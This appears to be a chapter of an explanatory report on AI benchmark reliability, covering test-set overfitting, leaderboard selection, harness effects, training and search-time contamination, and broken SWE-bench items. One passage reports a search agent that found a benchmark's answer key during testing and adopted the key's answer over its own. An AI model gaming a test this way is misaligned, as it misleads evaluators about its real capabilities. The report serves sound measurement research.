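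The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout. By luck, each of the 500 chosen attributes matched the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and these small advantages added up. The standard error of a score on 10,000 examples is only half a point, so an ordinary confidence interval would have been narrow and would have missed the classifier's true accuracy.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the theoretical worst case. If designers see all earlier results, the excess after $k$ models on $n$ items can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For models fixed in advance, it grows only with $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. If the training and holdout results agree closely, the analyst learns only that they agree; otherwise she receives a figure with random noise added. This prevented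 the overfitting in the experiment with random labels.

Overfitting of this kind has often been much smaller in practice than the theory allows. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants frequently scored better on the reused test set than on a set used once. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Researchers who rebuilt well-known image tests also found that the models ranked in much the same order as before.

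Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by training 36,000 small models on five benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate. They picked the version that scored best on a validation set and the one that scored best on the test set, then compared their test scores. For 20 of the 24 combinations of architecture and benchmark in the main results, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the two methods gave the same test score in 48% of runs, nearly always because they had picked the same version. Rankings of architectures hardly changed when all of them were tuned on the test set.

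Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if everyone does it and says so. This is reasonable for rankings, but a threshold decision depends on the score itself. They found a bias of roughly half a standard deviation on the image benchmarks, and bias, unlike noise, does not average out over more runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports a similarly mixed result. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, but in the other 40% or so, the search abandoned an earlier configuration for one that was worse on new data.

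One explanation for the small effects is that models built for the same benchmark make similar predictions, so much of their noise is shared. Another is that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible answers, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues. Bertran, Roth and Wu tested a third explanation, that successful strategies are simple, in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). They had an AI agent search for good models using a validation set, and a second agent summarise the winning strategy in as few as 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent largely reproduced the performance using only the summary and the training data. A message that short can carry very little information about the quirks of thousands of validation items, so most of the gain must have been real.

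The result changed when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. These gaps disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short summary.

Dangerous-capability testing can resemble this second condition. An evaluator who reads the transcript of every failure and rewrites the prompt until the model passes uses far more information than a list of scores, and her test may have only dozens of items. Bertran and colleagues found that agents searched just as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, and this restriction makes it possible to guarantee a margin of error. With 5,000 items and at most 50 attempts, that margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh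 improvement. By the same formula, a test of 200 items would have margins of about 12 and 23 points, too wide for most threshold decisions.

### Selection on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Users see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper written partly by staff of Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, found that a few companies were testing many variants privately and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

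To see how much this could matter, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated picking the best of many variants, but the paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

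Arena's *Our response* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants and that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap. Both objections seem right, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy ratings still gains from the noise, even when the difference is not statistically significant. The intervals extended roughly 20 points either side of each rating, which implies a standard error of about 10 points. The best of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 20 points too high. Arena's own estimate is lower, at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

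Arena also points out that new users keep voting after a model's release, so the advantage shrinks towards zero. It promised that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. A fixed test set gets no new data, so the evaluator has to set some items aside before tuning begins.

### Separate items for tuning and for the final score

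The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a three-way split in its best-practice document of July 2026:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% of items | Comparing prompts, settings and other elicitation choices |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of items | The final reported score only |

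No item may appear in more than one set, and evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while tuning. The Network describes tuning on the reported items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, so that readers can judge how much selection took place. The split draws on the approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, which also asks researchers to report negative results. Evaluators should keep each family of related items within one set, because a prompt tuned on one member may contain the trick that solves another.

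A strict split between development and test items doesn't settle what to do when something breaks during the final test. The testing organisation METR, formerly ARC Evals, addressed this in example guidelines from March 2024. They divide failures into three types, including spurious and real failures. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on any task, as when faulty agent code cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. The evaluator may fix it during the final test and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluator may work on real failures using the development items, but must leave them unfixed in the final test.

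The guidelines call the remaining type a tradeoff, where a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of its computing budget. The evaluator can either fix such failures in the final test, or make a reasonable effort to fix them on the development items and accept those that remain.

These repairs mostly turn failures into successes, so the final figure estimates what the model could do with a bit more elicitation rather than how often this exact system succeeds. Under the guidelines, evaluators should explain failed runs in writing so that an outside reviewer can check the explanations against the transcripts. They should also treat a much higher score on the development items as a warning of overfitting. ARC Evals described its rules as informed guesses and had not yet tested whether the three types of failure behave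 as expected.

### The cost of a split on a small test

On a test of 40 tasks, the recommended split leaves eight to twelve for the final measurement. If the system passes seven of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%, compared with 55% to 82% if it passes 28 of 40.

Holding back tasks can make the estimate less accurate overall. Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their results on each task have a correlation of 0.8. If she reports the best score on all 40 tasks, it will be about 5 points too high on average, and its typical error, including both bias and chance, will be about 8 points. A score on ten fresh tasks is unbiased, but its typical error is 14.5 points.

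The better argument for splitting the tasks is that the evaluator rarely knows how large the bias is. The 5-point estimate is for ten configurations fixed in advance. If she has rewritten prompts after reading the failures, the bias could be much larger, and no standard interval would reveal it. The interval from ten fresh tasks is wide, but tuning has not biased it.

She can often ease this tradeoff. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more, so she might tune on ten of the 40 tasks and keep 30 for the test. She could also tune on similar public tasks and save all 40 for the end. Or she could divide the 40 tasks into four groups, tune on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each group has served as the test. Every task then contributes to the score without having influenced the configuration that attempted it.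 This requires a tuner that remembers nothing from earlier rounds, which rules out a person but not an automated agent that the evaluator restarts each time. Because each round may produce a different configuration, the score describes the tuning procedure rather than a single configuration.

### How far the set-up moves a score on the same items

Tuning matters little when configurations give similar results, as they often do on simple question-and-answer tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, tried different prompts and temperatures with one open model on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions the differences were not statistically significant.

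The scaffold matters more when a model has to act as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Evaluators can adapt the scaffold to each model to get its best performance, but Epoch AI warns that this risks tuning on the test and makes models harder to compare.

For open models, which many companies host, Epoch AI found that the choice of provider caused the most variation in scores. The model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to the news site The Decoder, which read the scores from Epoch AI's chart. Some providers cut answers short, returned nothing or rejected requests because of rate limits. Unlike in its usual tests, Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, so the low scores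 partly measure unreliable service.

Developers also change their own set-ups between releases. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6. A rise in the published score between releases may therefore come partly from changes to the set-up.

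The largest difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and goals without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two harnesses (scaffolds). With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

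| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. The widely quoted 99.9% is the best of six results, but choosing the best result explains very little of the gap, because the lowest of the six is 96.7%.

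Overfitting probably doesn't explain the advantage either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same two settings in July, after staff examined failed attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The advantage remained when ARC Prize tested Astra on a semi-private set of games. OpenAI also uses these settings in its own products, so they were not special to this test.

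ARC Prize will continue to report scores from both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

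## Test items the model has already seen

Tuning fits the evaluator's set-up to the test items, but the model itself can also have an advantage if it saw the items, their answers or close copies of them before or during the test. This is called contamination. Some kinds of exposure only give the model an answer while others give it practice, so how badly contamination misleads readers about performance on new tasks depends on how the exposure happened.

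### Exact copies in the training data

Developers train language models on text collected from the web, where many benchmarks are published. They try to filter the test items out, but the filters sometimes fail. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one of the last training stages. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, and has since fixed the error. There is no reason to think Olmo is worse than other models in this respect, but most developers don't release the data an outsider would need to check.

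Training on the test can raise a score a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of a model with 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on the six benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. The effect was very uneven, with the score rising from 22% to 40% on problems from one mathematics competition but staying at 77.5% on those from another. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored higher than the contaminated one, averaging 61%.

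Memorizing an answer doesn't help a model with new questions, but an item with a worked solution can also teach a method, so some of the gain may carry over. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by splitting three benchmarks in half, fine-tuning Olmo 3 on one half, and testing it on both halves and on a related benchmark. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about short stories, and MBPP consists of short Python exercises. The table gives accuracy in percent.

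| Benchmark and training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, near-equivalents | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
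| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, near-equivalents | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

When the training data included exact copies of half the MBPP test items, the model mostly memorised them, gaining 17 points on that half and 2 on the other. On MuSR, it improved by about 20 points on both halves, so it must have learned something that applies to the whole benchmark. The ZebraLogic result is hard to interpret because many items in the half that wasn't copied were already in Olmo's training data.

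### Paraphrases and near-equivalents

Spiesberger and colleagues call the near-equivalents in the table semantic duplicates. These are training examples that share the logic of a test item but not its wording, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's training data contain a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method. Training on semantic duplicates is called soft contamination.

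To find out how often training data contains duplicates of test items, the researchers converted all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data into embeddings. For each test item, they took the most similar training examples and asked a language model to judge which were true duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. MBPP's exercises are so elementary that any large body of Python code will contain solutions to them, which makes its figure less alarming. It is more worrying that the filters developers normally use removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27% of those for MBPP.

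A second experiment aimed for a realistic level of contamination. For a given MBPP item, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were true duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near-equivalents of 125 MuSR items, four for each. They trained three small models on this mixture and compared them with copies trained on the clean data. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 MuSR items, which had no duplicates in the mixture. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57% to 51%.

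Calling the rate "realistic" needs some care, because it comes from MBPP, one of the most heavily duplicated benchmarks, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows what would happen if a benchmark like MuSR were copied as widely as MBPP.

One way to check for contamination is to write new items in the same way as the old ones and look for a drop in accuracy. This check may miss soft contamination that also raises scores on the untouched half of the benchmark, because the model really has become more accurate on that narrow population of items. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation and argue that the gains mostly do not extend beyond the benchmark.

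The evidence for the last step is weaker than the rest. The benchmark related to MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%, and a modest improvement may not show up in a model so close to chance. The benchmark related to ZebraLogic consists of science questions, not logic puzzles. MBPP was paired with a more reasonable comparison, the programming test HumanEval, and the gain did carry over, with scores rising from 55% to 67%. The models in the split-half experiment also learned from worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so they may have picked up better ways of reasoning along with the content of the items. It is still unclear how far the effects of soft contamination carry over to related tasks.

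### Practice on the format and task type

A developer can prepare a model for a test without training on any of its items, for example by adding other multiple-choice questions to the training data or by choosing the data mixture that gives the best scores on popular benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as malpractice. Developers want models to be good at answering questions, and it would be odd to forbid them to train for it. But scores are hard to compare when some models have had more of this training than others.

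They took 56 base models (models that have not yet been through instruction training), with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used for pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat chance, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is how far newer models lead older ones that used the same computing power. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

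The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 examples from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the training, and some went from guessing to scoring well above chance. Accuracy still rose with computing power afterwards, so the extra training had not pushed every model up to the same ceiling.

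Memorised test items could also have produced the original lead, but a further experiment makes this unlikely for MMLU. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. When the researchers presented the same questions with a lettered list of options, as in MMLU, a lead of similar size appeared. The items had not changed, so the newer models must have been better at the format.

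Whether this practice counts as real skill depends on the task. Learning to pick a letter from a list helps on every multiple-choice test, including ones nobody has written yet, but it doesn't help a user whose question has no list attached. Practice at school mathematics is closer to real skill, because GSM8K is supposed to measure the ability to solve such problems step by step. But the practice does distort comparisons between models, because a lead that a competitor can erase with a little fine-tuning is weak evidence of which model has the better underlying abilities.

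In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the score after equal training may be more useful than the score before it. A model can fail a test just because it has never seen the format, and anyone who has the model's weights can train it on that format.

### Answers found during the test

Agents that can search the web may find the test itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three Perplexity search agents in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a study from the data company Scale AI. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and flagged any copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 hard questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and between 2% and 4% on GPQA. In one log, the agent worked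 out its own answer, compared it with the answer key it had found, and chose the key's answer.

The researchers then blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the score on all of HLE falls by only half a point, because so few questions were affected. The estimate of the drop is also rough, since with some 80 questions per agent its standard error is around 7 points unless the answers to each question are closely correlated between runs.

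When Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages older than the benchmark, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell further below the default, which suggests that newer pages outside Hugging Face also helped. Some of those pages may have contained leaked answers, and others only useful information. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

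Agents that search the web can come across the answers to test questions during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked for medical exam questions on any site, including forums and revision websites. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of a sample of 100 questions from the test MedQA. An open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in another medical test, MedMCQA. In March 2026 Anthropic also reported problems of this kind on BrowseComp, a test of web research.

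Web access can raise an agent's score because the agent searches well or because it finds the test's answers online. It is hard to tell which from the score alone, but only search skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody has posted. Blocking sites known to contain the answers helps a little. Running the agent in a closed environment with a fixed collection of documents is safer, though it no longer tests search on the live web.

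### How evaluators detect exposure

Most published filters look for text overlap. The developer cuts each test item into overlapping runs of words, searches the training data for each run, and flags the item if enough of them turn up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating an item as suspicious if eight-word runs from the training data cover more than 80% of it. These filters catch copies but miss almost everything reworded, as the Olmo search showed. They also require access to the training data. Outsiders can search the web instead, as *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) did with a search engine and a public web archive. But web searches miss private data, and query length limits rule out tests with long passages.

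A recall test, which requires only access to the model, hides part of a test item and counts how often the model fills it in correctly. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model has seen the item unless the hidden part is hard to guess. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) blanked out key terms in the abstracts of scientific papers. Llama 3.1 405B correctly filled in 48% of the blanks for papers published before its training cutoff (the date of its latest training data) and 43% for later papers, which it could not have seen in training. Only the five-point difference suggests memory. Recall tests can also miss items the model has seen, since a model can benefit from an item without being able to recite it.

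Another test uses the order of the items in a benchmark file, which is usually fixed and carries no meaning. The evaluator feeds the model the items in that order, records the probability the model assigns to the text, and repeats this with, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model has never seen the file, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. When the test works, it gives unusually clear evidence, with a known rate of false alarms. It fails if the developer shuffled the items before training or if the training data included them only separately, on different websites. It also requires the model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

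Test-makers can add a long random sequence that occurs nowhere else, often called a canary string, to a benchmark's files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it, and evaluators can later check whether a model can complete it. If it can, the model has almost certainly trained on a document containing the string, though perhaps only a web page about the benchmark. A model that fails this check may still have trained on copies of test items without the string, such as a single question somebody pasted into a forum.

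Comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff is the most intuitive way to detect whether it has already seen test items. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites a March 2023 post reporting that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Most gaps are much smaller and harder to interpret, because old and new items may also differ in difficulty or topic.

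If a model's accuracy doesn't drop on questions from after its training cutoff, that doesn't show that the source material for earlier questions was absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 1,643 mathematics and physics questions from papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models on them. Accuracy was 2.2 points higher after the cutoff than before it (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8), which gave no sign of contamination. Yet on fill-in-the-blank questions from papers of the same kind, most models scored 1 to 5 points lower after the cutoff. Rewriting the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a known drop after the cutoff, also made the drop disappear. The rewritten questions may no longer have resembled the source closely enough to trigger recall, so rewriting could be useful to test-makers.

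### Why exposure is not the same as inflation

All these methods look for exposure. What a reader of the score needs to know is how much exposure raised it. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on item $i$, the effect on a test of $n$ items is

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{exposed}} \left(p_i^{\text{exposed}} - p_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Detecting contamination shows which test items a model has seen, but not how much exposure raised its chance of solving each one. If the model would have solved an item anyway, exposure adds nothing. Looking only at seen items also leaves out practice effects, which raise the chance of success on items the model never saw. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* gives contamination rates from 1% to 47% for six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally did significantly better on contaminated items in ARC and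 HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed items is still risky, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues assume they are equally difficult in the study of medical questions. On MedQA, however, Tongyi Deep Research scored 88% on questions where its searches returned benchmark-related pages and 93% on the others. It is more likely that the agent searched longer on hard questions, and so came across more of these pages, than that the pages made its answers worse.

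The same problem affects their main estimate, that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 biomedical questions from HLE and its 20.8% on the 77 questions where no benchmark-related page turned up. But the agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the difference is probably due to chance or to differences in difficulty. Han and colleagues used a much better design, blocking the source and rerunning the same questions. On GPQA, their simple comparison of affected and unaffected questions showed no benefit from leaked answers, but the rerun showed a benefit for one agent.

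Evaluators can't easily rerun training, so they often reword the test items and treat any drop in accuracy as the inflation. *CleanScore* (2026) tests this method by deliberately training a model on the original wording and then measuring its advantage on paraphrases it had never seen. A substantial share of the advantage remained after the rewording, so the drop underestimates the inflation, and scores can be inflated even when there is no drop. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also argues that a negative result from these tests is impossible to interpret, because nobody has calibrated them against known amounts of contamination.

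That paper also separates memorisation's effect on scores from its effect on rankings. If every model has memorised a benchmark to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. The shared rise can still push a model's score over a fixed threshold, as a lucky draw of easy items can.

### Private items

The usual remedy is to keep the items secret. This prevents models from training on exact copies or finding the answers online, provided nobody leaks them. Secrecy is hard to maintain because an evaluator who tests a model through its developer's servers sends the developer every question and has to trust the developer not to keep them.

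Keeping test items secret does less to prevent other kinds of contamination. A private exercise on flattening a nested list is no newer to a model than a public one, because solutions are all over the web. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training on questions of the same type. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set deals with one of them. The exact count is not very reliable, since two outside coders who applied the scheme to published documents agreed only slightly better than chance. But the paper is right that test-makers cannot rule out contamination during a run when they release a benchmark, because it depends on what the agent can access at the time. Whoever publishes the score therefore has to report it.

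Outsiders can't check private test items for mistakes the way OpenAI did when it audited the public SWE-bench Verified. METR keeps many of its tasks private, so readers have to take more on trust than they would with a public benchmark.

An independent body can reduce the problem of trust by holding the test items itself. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to the NIST (2026) road map, researchers can submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in its own closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

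The programme is still very small. It began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists the subjects as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, none of which is a dangerous capability. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually, but for now its *FAQs* warn against expecting results on these tasks to resemble results on new data and tasks. Withholding the test items protects scores from contamination, but it doesn't make three tasks representative of others.

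Private tests may also not stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, the state in which a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models. For each one they took the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ and computed

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

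where SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more. Private and public benchmarks had similar levels. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own.

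The number 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating the analysis, they treated a test with $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so a test with 2,500 items counts as having 50. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth-best scores 87%, the index is 0.80, even though the two scores differ by more than three standard errors when all 2,500 items are counted. When the researchers used the real item counts, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band (there are five).

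The comparison between private and public tests rests on four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks in general would run from 15% to 85%, so the comparison could have missed even a large difference. A test can also be saturated without being contaminated. Models can bunch together at the top of a private test because they have all mastered the tasks, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, or because the test is too short to separate them. Their result is a fair warning to test-makers who expect secrecy to keep a benchmark useful for years, but it doesn't show whether secrecy prevents contamination from inflating scores. Testing that would require giving the same models public and private items of equal difficulty and comparing the results.

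## Wrong, unfair and guessable test items

A test that no model has seen before can still give misleading scores if its items are faulty. Wrong answer keys and graders that reject correct work make scores too low, so even a perfect system can't reach 100%. Scores come out too high when systems can guess answers or exploit loopholes in the scoring.

Some items also have unstated requirements. For example, a programming task may ask for a bug fix, while its hidden tests accept only a fix that gives a new function a particular name. A good programmer will probably fail, but a system that has seen the original solution can pass. Such items lower most scores and favour whichever system has seen the most original solutions.

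### What 5% of broken items does to a score near 95%

Suppose a share $b$ of the items are broken. A system passes a share $a$ of the sound items and a share $q$ of the broken ones, so its score is

$$x = (1-b)\,a + b\,q$$

The evaluator wants to know $a$. Since $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, all she can say is that

$$\frac{x-b}{1-b} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{x}{1-b}$$

If 5% of a test's items are broken and a system scores 95%, its accuracy on the sound items is between 94.7% and 100%, so it may fail as many as one sound item in 19 or none at all. For a system that scores 50%, the range is just as wide (47.4% to 52.6%), but it matters less because the system fails about half the sound items either way. A longer test doesn't narrow the range if the same share of its items is broken.

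If 25 items on a 500-item test are broken and reject every honest answer, no system can honestly score above 95%, and an honest score would never trigger a safeguard that takes effect at 96%. A score above 95% is therefore a warning. A system that scores 97%, for example, has passed at least ten of the broken items. Either it had inside knowledge or got lucky, or those items were not as broken as the evaluator thought.

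### SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in a public Python project. The AI system receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its changes. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, it published a new audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

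The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required details the task doesn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, and many correct solutions fail because the problem report never mentions that name. In another 26, the tests checked for functionality the task doesn't describe. One task describes a single bug, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other faults.

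The 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark, because faulty tasks are more common among those that a strong model often fails. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set. If the engineers judged them correctly, that is the minimum error rate for the benchmark, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. An audit of tasks that a model often fails is also unlikely to find many tests that are too lenient.

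If no system could honestly pass any of the 82, the ceiling would be 83.6%. In the six months before the audit, the best published score had risen toward that ceiling, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django added this parameter around version 4.1, which it could have learned from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks in one run, they added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best score had gained in those six months.

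To look for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, trying different prompts over up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much each reply revealed, and a further check of the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of both the description and the solution. GPT-5.2 reconstructed a fix from a short piece of the description.

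OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The audit is good evidence of exposure, and the 31 tasks suggest that exposure helped. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent gain came from recall.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Only the flagged tasks were then reviewed, in two separate ways. A researcher working with AI agents that could run the code judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A review with five engineers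 per task found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two and leaves out any faults the filter missed.

The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, so at least 56 of them were on tasks the reviewers called broken by the first count, and at least 105 by the second.

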